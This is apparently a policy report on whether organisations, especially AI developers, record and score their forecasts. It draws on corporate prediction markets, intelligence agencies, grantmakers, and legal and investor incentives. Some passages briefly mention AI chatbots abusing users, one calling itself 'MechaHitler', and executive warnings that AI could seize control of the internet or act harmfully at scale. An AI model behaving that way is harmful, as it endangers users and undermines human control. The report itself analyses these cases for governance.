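The average penalty for the three forecasts that resolved is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time, though three forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by. On weapons, many respondents correctly doubted that AI would invent new kinds of threat, but they underestimated how much it could help a beginner with existing ones. Some also thought that OpenAI would be reluctant to report a higher level. Because OpenAI decides when to raise the level, their forecasts would have been about the company's honesty as much as its models.

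Predictions of actual incidents are rarer still. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 chatbots in normal use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The prediction excluded behaviour that users had deliberately provoked, and Grok's was partly provoked, so the *AI 2027* team listed the case only as a potential counterexample.

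Good scores on benchmark questions can't fill this gap. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of the risk of human extinction or other global catastrophes, so the scores gave no reason to prefer the optimists or the pessimists. When the institute launched LEAP, it planned later rounds on incidents and harms and on AI safety and alignment. Questions with deadlines a year or two away would be the most useful, since the 2022 tournament's next questions don't resolve until 2030.

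## What happened when other organisations scored their forecasts

AI developers don't seem to have published long records of their staff's forecasts, but other organisations have tried scoring theirs for years. They include a carmaker, two intelligence services and two charitable funders. Most found that their staff forecast fairly well. Several stopped scoring anyway, often because the people who had pushed for it left or managers had little use for the results.

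### Prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch

In April 2005 a group of Google employees launched an internal prediction market called Prophit. Staff used play money to bet on questions such as whether Gmail would have a chat feature by the end of the quarter. A ticket for "yes" paid 1 if the feature launched in time and 0 if it didn't, so a price of 0.70 implied a probability of about 70%.

Many of the questions came from Google's quarterly goals, which had to be measurable. The company advised teams to set goals they would meet 65% of the time, so every goal came with a rough forecast. Prophit covered more than 60% of the company-wide goals.

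In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) compared Google's market, Prophit, with those at Ford and at Koch Industries, a private company that makes fuels, chemicals and building materials. Cowgill had helped to create Prophit before he became an economist, so he wasn't a neutral judge of it, but the study reports the markets' failures.

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
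| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff with relevant expertise | Hand-picked staff |
| Main business topics | Company goals, outside events | Weekly car sales, new features | Prices, the economy, politics |
| Rewards | $10,000 in raffle prizes a quarter | A few $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |
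| Squared error compared with in-house experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8–9% lower |

The Ford comparison is the fairest, because Ford employed experts to forecast weekly sales and took their forecasts very seriously. But it covers only 78 forecasts, and a gap that large could be chance (*p* = 0.10). Google and Koch had no official forecasts, so the researchers used the estimates that in-house experts had made when they helped write the questions. Those experts may not have tried as hard as Ford's.

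Google's traders made their largest errors on deadlines. After allowing for other biases, they overpriced finishing a project on time by about 24 percentage points. They showed no clear bias about product quality or demand, and were about 11 points too pessimistic about events outside the company. People working on a project and their friends made about 10% of the trades and leaned towards optimism. Software engineers with longer service at Google's headquarters were less optimistic and made more profit. A 2% rise in Google's share price briefly made traders three to four points more optimistic.

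These biases had almost disappeared by the end of the period, as traders improved with experience and the bad ones tended to give up. In Ford's market on new car features, traders badly overestimated the appeal of features that had only lukewarm support among staff. That market had no time to improve because Ford changed the format after about two weeks.

### Why companies closed their markets

The economist Robin Hanson, who probably built the first corporate prediction market in 1990, was less impressed. According to the blog Information Transfer Economics (2015), he objected that whether the markets worked depends on what "worked" means, given that the companies discontinued them.

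Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and the odds of success on Prophit, its prediction market, were very low. In response to the forecast, management changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted, and made the hire the next quarter.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management shut down or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a famous failure, which they couldn't name. One motive they suggest is that an executive may prefer to be judged after a launch, when bad luck could explain a poor result, than by a market price that indicated trouble months earlier. Another is that management may already know about the problem and not want the whole staff to hear of it.

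A third motive is legal, because a market on an important project can create inside information, and the company may have to restrict its employees' share trading or tell investors early. Google left out the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. Staff can also misuse such information outside the company. In May 2026, US authorities charged a Google engineer who had allegedly used confidential company data to bet on a prediction market, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* (2026).

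In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Schwarz, the engineer who later revived the idea, explains why Prophit ended. Its founders had always meant it to become a public product, but online gambling law prevented this. Google lobbied for an exemption in March 2010, when few in Washington wanted looser rules after the financial crisis. The founders moved on to other jobs, and the last bets paid out in mid-2011. Cowgill later regretted that they had treated the internal market as a stepping stone to a public one.

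Schwarz launched a second market, Gleangen, in April 2020, when Google's staff had just gone home because of the pandemic and badly wanted to know when offices would reopen. By late 2022, about 15,000 employees had placed a bet. To keep it going, Schwarz wrote, predicted and resolved more than a thousand questions about Google's core businesses over 18 months, alongside his main job. Any employee could add a question, but most people are bad at writing them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. None of Schwarz's three managers in that period approved of his spending a day a week on the project, even though company policy allowed it.

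Schwarz also struggled to find managers who would act on the forecasts. Google's data centre planners needed accurate forecasts because ordering too much equipment could waste hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of their managers accepted that Gleangen would improve accuracy, but the company rewarded them for a process that was transparent and easy to adjust, which a market might have disrupted. Schwarz had earlier built a prototype that forecast safety measurements at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars. A vice president there objected that it would help communicate those measurements across the company when his division was trying to restrict access to them.

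Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland advised the lending company Upstart on whether to adopt a prediction market in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021). Schwarz takes from their paper the principle that a market must cost less than its information is worth. Even an accurate market doesn't meet that condition if it changes no decisions.

Google's 2022 forecasting contest on large language models is the closest published parallel to an AI developer scoring its own forecasts. Schwarz and the leaders of Google's main language model team asked staff about technical milestones and about when Google would add the models to its products. Six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT and Google's executives rushed to respond. Schwarz realised he had asked the wrong questions. Staff had predicted the size of Google's next model and whether Gmail would use a language model, but executives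 would have wanted forecasts about OpenAI and Microsoft. Google does not appear to have published how accurate the forecasts were.

His conclusion was that forecasts about competitors avoid most of the office politics, because they embarrass nobody in the building.

### A Canadian intelligence unit that kept score

Intelligence analysts can't easily make their forecasts come true, so their records are easier to interpret than those of a company forecasting its own deadlines. Alan Barnes ran a division of analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister. He gave them a set of phrases with fixed numerical meanings, such as 10% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "almost certain". According to Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, the numbers appeared only in the division's internal drafts, and the final reports used the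 phrases alone. Barnes could therefore score his analysts without persuading ministers to accept percentages.

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined reports that 15 of these analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. Two experts from outside the division judged the outcomes, and agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both checked. Of the forecasts in the reports, 1,514 had both a numerical probability and a clear outcome.

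The analysts' forecasts were very accurate, with a Brier score of 0.074. Giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. On average the analysts were underconfident, especially about difficult and important questions.

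Mandel and Barnes corrected most of this underconfidence by moving each forecast to a more extreme point on the division's scale, so that 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%. This cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. However, they tuned and tested the correction on the same forecasts, and a forecast of 100% allows no possibility of error. They advise other agencies to study their own errors before trying a similar correction.

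Vague wording caused the most trouble. The experts couldn't clearly judge the outcomes of about 20% of the numerical forecasts, mostly because the analysts hadn't defined the event precisely enough. Of all unconditional forecasts, 16% had no number because they used words like "could" and "might", which the division considered too imprecise to translate into probabilities. Counting the unclear outcomes as partial ones raised the score to 0.090, and treating "could" and "might" as 50% raised it to 0.097, but neither change makes much difference to the overall verdict.

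The choice of questions may matter more. The analysts chose what to forecast, and some of their forecasts sound easy, such as one that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) welcomed the study but worried about comparing the analysts with experts who had answered different questions in earlier research.

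Barnes's scoring lasted partly because analysts already had to choose a phrase, and recording its number took only seconds. Tracking the outcomes took far longer, which is one reason other agencies hardly ever do it. The Canadian research had gone on for roughly a decade when *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that most intelligence organisations still did not track their accuracy.

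### American trials and a tournament

In January 1976, thirty years before Barnes, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began adding percentages to forecasts in some of its reports, along with a letter from A to C for the analyst's confidence in the sources. It surveyed 750 readers and received 128 replies. Most favoured the percentages but cared little for the letters, so the agency kept the percentages and extended them to all major judgements in one series of reports.

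The practice faded within a few years. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) attributes this largely to the departure of the officials who had sponsored it. A deputy secretary of defence who had demanded clearer probabilities left in January 1977, and the agency's director, who had wondered why analysts couldn't use percentages as weather forecasters do, left seven months later. Few readers missed the numbers, and none of the 97 producers and users of intelligence interviewed in 1977 mentioned the trials as an example to follow.

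One analyst who wrote the reports also blamed poor training and the agency's failure to track its accuracy consistently. That failure may have been the most damaging, because without a record readers could not tell whether to trust the agency more when it said "70%" than when it said "probably".

In 2010 the US intelligence community launched an internal prediction market. Researchers later compared it with ordinary intelligence reports by asking readers what probabilities the reports implied. The market was more accurate than these implied probabilities. But the same readers gave their own forecasts after reading the reports, and these were marginally more accurate than the market's. The reports apparently contained good information that their wording did not convey.

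A year after the market opened, IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, began the tournament that made superforecasters famous. Five university-based teams competed to forecast world events. IARPA supplied questions with deadlines and funded the work for four years, so the teams didn't have to persuade a manager each quarter to continue it. The winning team, Tetlock and Mellers's Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different conditions. Short training in probability and working in teams both improved their accuracy. The project then grouped the best 2% of its first-year forecasters into elite teams, where they did better still.

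It was probably easier to score the volunteers honestly because a bad score might hurt their pride but didn't threaten a project or a promotion.

### Judging reasoning or results

Most intelligence agencies hold analysts accountable for how they gather evidence and argue from it, whereas scoring measures how their forecasts turned out. Managers have some reason to prefer judging the process, since luck can make a careful analyst wrong or a careless one right.

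Early laboratory experiments supported them. Mandel and Barnes cite research from the 1980s in which people were less overconfident when they had to justify their predictions of other people's personality traits. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of procedural and outcome accountability on judgment quality*, compared accountability for method with accountability for results. Participants made better judgements when told that someone would evaluate their method, but their answers became more erratic when they were told that only the result would count.

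A much longer experiment had a different result. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly divided more than a thousand forecasters in the Good Judgment Project into four groups for ten months. The researchers judged one group on accuracy, one on the quality of its reasoning and one on both, and did not judge the fourth. Forecasters who were judged did better than those who weren't. Those judged on accuracy did better than those judged on reasoning, and their lead grew over time.

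Judging people on their reasoning was still useful, because their explanations helped readers make better forecasts. Forecasters judged on both reasoning and accuracy were more accurate than those judged on reasoning alone, and shared their knowledge better than those judged on accuracy alone.

The length of the experiments may explain the conflict. Outcome accountability helps people who can see their results and adjust, and a participant in a single laboratory session has little chance to do so. Forecasters who receive their scores years later would probably have the same problem. For AI developers, this suggests scoring the forecasts that come due within months and reviewing the reasoning behind the rest. Anthropic's annual compliance review covers only process. Employees may not respond as the volunteers did, however. If a poor score could hurt their chances of promotion, they might avoid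 difficult questions.

### Funders that scored their own grants

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. It made forecasting part of its staff's existing work by including an optional table for predictions in the form they use to recommend grants. The table has columns for the probability, the event and the date. One entry gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. A database stores the predictions and later shows each person how well calibrated they have been.

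Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 and had scored 743 of them as true or false. The Brier score was 0.217, not much better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. The predictions were fairly well calibrated, except that events given a chance above 90% happened only slightly more than half the time. Only eight predictions fell in that range, so two or three surprises could account for the gap. However, grantmakers who want a grant approved also have a reason to overstate their confidence.

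The staff were weaker at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. They scored 0.037 on the measure Prieto used, where 0 is useless and 0.25 is perfect. Most of them had spent seconds or minutes on each prediction. Prieto wasn't sure that more effort would be worthwhile, because calibration is useful by itself and staff had other things to do. That seems a sensible compromise, and it is probably one reason the practice survived. Coefficient Giving says it still uses forecasting internally.

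Low effort also left the record incomplete. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, mainly because staff usually wait to score them until a grant comes up for renewal. People typically scored their own predictions, and could give themselves the benefit of the doubt without noticing.

Another funder, the charity evaluator GiveWell, had similar problems. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts that GiveWell staff made from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had outcomes. The probabilities were slightly too extreme, but staff were more concerned about forecasts that came due before anyone could check them. In January 2022, for example, they gave a 60% chance that a water treatment programme would reach a certain level of cost-effectiveness by April 2023, but by then GiveWell didn't have enough new data to update its estimate. GiveWell concluded that its staff and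 grantees were often too optimistic about timelines, and it planned to repeat the review every year.

### What should carry over to AI developers

Optimism about deadlines is the finding most likely to apply to AI developers. It appeared at a software company and a charity evaluator when they forecast their own projects, and developers' dated safety goals are also promises about their own projects. A team that says it is 90% sure of finishing a safeguard by June may well be overconfident. The company could get a better estimate by also asking engineers who know the work but aren't on the team, since trades by such people made prices in Google's internal prediction market more accurate.

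Secrecy need not prevent an AI company from scoring its forecasts. It rules out a market open to thousands of employees, but Koch's market had only 57 traders and the Canadian unit only 15 analysts. The Canadian unit also showed that an organisation can record probabilities without publishing them. Koch is a weaker precedent because its traders forecast things like unemployment and commodity prices, which they could all follow in the news, whereas AI company staff who know about a secret model may not be free to discuss it with the colleagues best placed to correct them.

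Short lead times needn't rule out scoring either. At Google and Koch, market prices from the first 24 hours of trading were more accurate than the in-house experts' forecasts, so a developer could collect useful forecasts in the month between OpenAI's July and August assessments of its models' cyberattack abilities. Learning from mistakes may be harder. The optimism in Google's forecasts took more than two years to fade, and AI developers release several generations of models in that time, so staff might learn to predict one kind of model just as the company replaces it.

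The Canadian analysts' accuracy probably won't carry over to AI developers. The analysts forecast at most about a year ahead, often in situations where it was safest to predict no change, while forecasters who expected AI to change slowly have done badly. The analysts also averaged about 100 scored forecasts each, a record no developer can build on models crossing its highest capability threshold. Longer-range forecasts won't fill the gap, because Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that they are often too imprecise to judge. Developers would have to rely on smaller questions about test results and deadlines, and accuracy on those may reveal little about their judgement of catastrophic risks.

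A company that controls an outcome can act on a forecast and so make it wrong, a problem that only the corporate cases share. After six failed quarters, a Google employee could reasonably have bet against the executive hire again, and would have lost because management had finally acted on the market's forecast. Similarly, if a pessimistic forecast leads an AI developer to put more people on a safeguard, the forecasters who gave the warning will get the worst scores. The company could reduce this unfairness by collecting a second round of forecasts after it announces the change and scoring the two rounds separately.

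Some of the work that exhausted Schwarz should now take much less effort. AI agents can draft questions, search internal records for outcomes and flag ambiguous wording, though a person outside the team should still check how the questions are resolved. Agents won't stop managers from ignoring the forecasts. Someone senior has to want them for a particular decision, as Barnes did when he wanted to know how good his analysts were.

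Forecasts about rivals might be the easiest place to start. Anthropic needs them anyway for its promise to delay dangerous development, and a bad result would not embarrass any of its own teams. Anthropic may already be collecting them. According to Schwarz, an employee announced in 2024 that the company had launched an internal prediction market with a "focus on decision-makers". Anthropic does not appear to have published the market's questions or accuracy, so outsiders cannot tell whether it produced a lasting record or lapsed as Prophit did.

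## Why AI companies and their staff do or do not keep score

An AI company that forecasts well might still prefer not to write its forecasts down. A recorded probability can embarrass the employee who gave it, and investors, competitors, regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers would want to see it. Economists have studied the personal incentives of forecasters for decades. Evidence about AI companies is thinner and comes mostly from their policies, their share offerings and a few accounts by former staff.

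### Blame and reputation

Suppose an employee believes there is a 20% chance that a new model will cause a serious security incident within a year. If she records 20% and the incident happens, her colleagues will ask why she didn't warn them more strongly, and she will receive 10 units of blame. If she records 60% and nothing happens, they will think she is slightly alarmist, and she will receive 2 units. She receives no blame in the other two cases.

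| What she records | Expected blame | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 | 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.6² = 0.32 |

If she cares only about blame, she should exaggerate whenever she thinks the chance is above one in six, given the blame assumed here. Honesty would give her the best expected Brier score, but in a real company she would care about both, so the score has to matter enough to outweigh the blame. In this example, 20% becomes the better answer only if a full point of Brier penalty matters more to her than 2.5 units of blame. If a company circulates a leaderboard but its managers punish missed warnings, she may still report 60%.

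The bias can also run the other way. If a forecast of 60% would delay a product launch, her blame for a false alarm might be 5 instead of 2. Her expected blame for saying 60% would then be 4.0, making 20% the safer forecast. The same person might overstate a risk on a security team and understate it on a product team.

The blame for a wrong forecast also depends on what others forecast. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled managers whose bosses don't know which of them are able. Able managers have real information, so they tend to reach the same conclusion, while the others are guessing. A boss who sees two managers agree thinks better of both, even if they turn out to be wrong, because bad luck can fool able people in the same way. The second manager to speak may therefore do best by repeating the first, regardless of her own information.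 In the model, this happens only if able people tend to make the same mistakes. AI forecasts fit that condition well, because a stall in training methods would make every well-informed optimist wrong at once. If the chief executive has publicly forecast a milestone for 2027, an engineer who expects it in 2032 has little to gain by being the first to say so.

Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen (2006), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, found that how forecasters bias their forecasts depends on what they are competing for. Those who want to seem well informed shift their forecasts towards what people already expected, as long as the audience takes the forecasts at face value. If the audience recognises this bias, the forecasts become vague instead. Forecasters competing for a single prize exaggerate their differences. Suppose ten colleagues all believe an event has a 60%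 chance, and the one whose forecast scores best wins a prize. If all ten say 60%, each has a one in ten chance of winning. If one says 61% while the rest say 60%, that person wins whenever the event happens, which they all believe has a 60% chance.

Stock analysts behave roughly as these models predict. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones and were more likely to lose their jobs over inaccurate or bold forecasts. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that optimistic analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, after controlling for accuracy.

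Nobody seems to have published a similar study of AI company staff. One small hint comes from Anthropic's February 2026 poll of 16 employees, after which the company contacted the five whose answers pointed towards stricter safeguards. An employee who dislikes such conversations can avoid the next one by answering "no", though being contacted is hardly a punishment.

### Investors and publicity

A company has its own reputation to protect, and a lot of money depends on Anthropic's. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56–63 billion before fees. A 1% change in the share price would change that amount by roughly $600 million, so executives have a strong reason to care how each statement about the future sounds.

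It is less clear which way this pushes them. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", or promoting its products as so capable that they are dangerous. On that view, frightening forecasts help sell the products. Zvi Mowshowitz made the opposite complaint about the company's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thought Anthropic was downplaying the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

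Both criticisms could be right, because the company was addressing different audiences. In September 2026 Amodei warned that in six months to a year AI might be able to command a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. His prediction was vague, but it had a timeframe. In the prospectus a month later, Anthropic warned investors, without giving a timeframe, that its models might develop too quickly for its safety measures and that AI systems could act harmfully "independently and at scale".

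Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. The prospectus acknowledges "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but apparently gives no number. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that such a long list of risks to investors includes little about risks to everyone else.

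A forecast record would make it harder for a company to tell different audiences different things, which would benefit those audiences but put the company at a disadvantage. A company with accurate forecasts could also benefit. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that sellers of good products have a reason to disclose their quality, and that buyers then assume the worst about sellers who don't. Investors could treat a missing forecasting score the same way, but only if they expected every company to have one, and at present a company that publishes no score doesn't stand out from its competitors.

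### Estimates that could end up in court

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors people could sue it over harm caused by its models. The company also warned that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. A negligence case depends partly on whether the company could have foreseen the harm. An internal forecast giving the harm a 15% chance would help a plaintiff show that the company did foresee it, and the plaintiff's lawyers could demand the document.

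Juries may hold careful analysis against a company. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), Kip Viscusi gave almost 500 mock jurors cases in which a carmaker had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. The analysis did not protect the company from punitive damages, and jurors tended to award more if the company had placed a higher value on each life. The cases were hypothetical and about cars, but a lawyer who knew of the study might well advise an AI company to keep its risk estimates out of email.

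Staff can undermine that advice by speaking in public. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that an Anthropic researcher quit, warning that AI developers were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. The State of AI, a website, argues that this left the company with two bad options. If it described the risk as its own staff do, it would give "every plaintiff's lawyer, short seller and hostile senator" a useful document. If it played the risk down, a serving head of alignment science would be on record contradicting it, which the site thinks could be worse.

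Fear of lawsuits is reasonable, but it is a better argument against careless records than against all records. A court can also ask what a sensible developer would have found out, so a company can't protect itself just by choosing not to investigate. Anthropic already publishes estimates of the risk from biological weapons, and California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Once a company has put such assessments in writing, keeping scored forecasts about test results and security incidents adds less legal exposure than it would at a company that had never written anything down.

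Companies can sometimes keep documents out of court by having lawyers direct the work, but this conflicts with outside checking. Anthropic promises in its safety policy to give outside reviewers its risk reports with very few redactions. A footnote makes an exception for information that could lose its legal confidentiality if shared. Anthropic expects to use this exception rarely, but a company whose lawyers directed all its forecasting would need it routinely.

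### Securities law and the prospectus

In the US, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies from some private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out to be wrong. Investors generally lose if the company labelled the forecast as one and included meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove the company knew the forecast was false. The protection doesn't cover initial public offerings or companies that don't yet file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's prospectus is for an initial public offering, so the act doesn't protect the forecasts in it. Judges can still dismiss a claim if the warnings around a forecast were specific enough, but this defence is less certain.

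This gives Anthropic's lawyers a good reason to avoid dates and percentages. On November 2, 2026, the company warned that it might soon meet its threshold for accelerated AI progress. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the warning rested on internal estimates and expectations for future models. Anthropic therefore had private forecasts about its future models and thought them important enough to mention to investors. Zinner points out that when Anthropic announced eight days later that it had met the threshold, it still did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

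The same law also made Anthropic correct itself in public. Zinner compared what the company told investors about noticing a speed-up in its own research:

| Version | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2 | It had already failed to identify one in time |
| November 10 | The admission stayed, and Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold |

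The November 2 change admits that the company was late to recognise an important trend, and few developers have published anything so close to an admission of a failed forecast. Courts have ruled that companies can mislead investors by presenting something as a possibility when it has already happened, which may explain the new wording. The SEC may also have asked for it. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that companies often revise a prospectus in response to comments from SEC staff, though some changes reflect new events or management's choices. The SEC normally publishes its comment letters some weeks after a review ends, so outsiders may soon learn whether it asked for this change.

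Leaving forecasts out of a prospectus is also risky. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a prospectus can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about the basis for it. If Anthropic's staff had privately put the chance of meeting the threshold by December at 95%, telling investors only that it "may" happen could look evasive. If they had put it at 40%, a record of that forecast would help show that the company wrote what it believed. Forecast records are therefore risky mainly for companies whose public statements differ from their private forecasts.

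Once Anthropic is a listed company filing regular reports, the 1995 protection should cover most of its ordinary forecasts. Securities law will then be a weaker explanation for why the company doesn't publish probabilities, although the SEC can still bring a case over a misleading one.

### Trade secrets

Forecasts of future models can reveal a developer's plans, its computing budget and which research methods are working, so a company may leave out detail when it publishes them. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR read the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97, according to Zinner. That is below 2, but someone who read only the public version might have guessed 1.3. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. It also thought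 Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

The redactions in METR's later investigation covered its reasons for believing that AI caused most of the continuing speed-up. Cotra works at METR but still had to rely on the public version when she wrote about it. Commercial secrecy is a serious concern here, and it also matters for safety, because a competitor that learned which methods worked could speed up its own development.

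But METR published the figure of 1.97 without the data behind it, and a company could do the same with its forecasting record while revealing very little to competitors. For example, it could let an outside judge see 200 confidential forecasts, then publish only the number of forecasts, their average Brier score, and the score a simple "nothing changes" forecast would have received on the same questions.

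Secrecy is an even weaker reason not to keep score internally. Anthropic promises to share its final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. That is only about 4% of its staff, which Mowshowitz puts at about 5,300, but it is easily enough people to make and judge forecasts about secret models.

### Bets and leaks

People who work at AI companies could also reveal what they expect by betting on public prediction markets, but their employers have reasons to stop them. An insider who bets can profit at the expense of other traders, reveal a launch date by moving the price, or delay a project to win the bet. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. US prosecutors have since charged a Google engineer over similar allegations.

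These rules make public markets on AI milestones less accurate, because the best-informed people can't legitimately use much of what they know. The rules don't prevent a company from privately asking the same people for probabilities. An internal play-money market avoids the risk of insider profits, though the company still has to control who can see the prices.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company treated even a rough timeline as confidential. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had fired him for sharing a document about safety preparations with three outside researchers. He said that when he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. This is his side of a dispute, and OpenAI has said it disagrees with many of his claims. If he is right, the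 company treated the date as secret while several industry leaders were giving similar dates in interviews.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, told the New York Times in 2024 that OpenAI had asked him to forecast AI progress after he joined its governance team in 2022. Neither man's account describes anyone later scoring the forecasts. First-hand accounts of internal forecasting are rare, and both of these come from people who left OpenAI on bad terms, so they may not be typical of other teams or companies.

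### What staff are free to say

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that banned them from criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox published the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI released most former employees from the ban. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, and said Anthropic would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

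Under its current policy, Anthropic promises not to use such clauses in a way that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Staff can report possible breaches of the safety policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. If the report concerns the executive in charge of the policy, at least one recipient must sit on the board. The board also gets a quarterly update on reports, including ones the company could not substantiate. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated procedure that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

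These protections are real, but they would do little for someone who noticed that the company's forecasts were consistently wrong. The reporting channel is for breaches of Anthropic's policy, which doesn't require accurate forecasts. A former employee could probably say that the forecasts were terrible, but might break a confidentiality agreement by publishing the forecasts that proved it.

California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, or a violation of the law. A bad forecast that led the company to skip a safeguard might qualify, but a poor Brier score on its own would not. A company could close the gap by adding a sentence to its policy that lets staff report misleading use of internal forecasts.

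### Changing the incentives

The simplest improvement is to keep forecasts out of performance reviews. In the earlier example, this would remove much of the blame that made the employee say 60%, though colleagues would still gossip. A company should still measure accuracy, since forecasters in earlier experiments did better when researchers judged them on it. It could give people their scores privately and pay each person a small reward based only on their own score. It should not offer a single prize for the best forecaster, because that creates the incentive to say 61%.

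Anonymous pooling protects people better, but it needs a fairly large group. In a panel of 16, colleagues can often guess who gave the one alarming answer. A neutral administrator could hold the names and still send people their scores. The proposal to pool forecasts from signatories of the European Code applies the same idea to companies.

A company concerned about trade secrets or timing can seal its forecasts. It writes down a forecast, adds a long random string, and runs the text through a program that produces a short fingerprint called a cryptographic hash. It publishes only the fingerprint. Later it releases the full text, including the random string, and anyone can run the same program to check that nobody has changed it. Without the random string, an outsider who knew the question could try every percentage from 0 to 100 until one matched the fingerprint.

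A company could still exploit sealing by secretly sealing two forecasts of the same event, one at 10% and one at 90%, and later opening whichever did better. Its penalty would be 0.01 whether or not the event happened. The company can rule this out by sealing one numbered list of forecasts each quarter and committing to open the whole list on a fixed date. If some forecasts are still too sensitive to publish by then, an outside judge could check those privately.

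METR has shown that an outside judge can disagree with a developer in public. In May 2026, it concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought Anthropic's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way the company framed the questions. In earlier research, METR had also found it hard to get calibrated answers from similar surveys. METR tried to indicate in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions, which helps readers see which parts they are taking on trust.

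A reviewer's independence is harder to guarantee. The Associated Press reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but that AI companies give it access to models and free usage. A reviewer that depends on a company's invitation has some reason to stay on good terms with it. Anthropic's policy addresses part of this problem by barring reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. It also requires the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve each reviewer. A reviewer still usually has to assume that the company has handed over all the relevant forecasts, including the embarrassing ones. Sealing the list of forecasts in advance would make this much easier to check.

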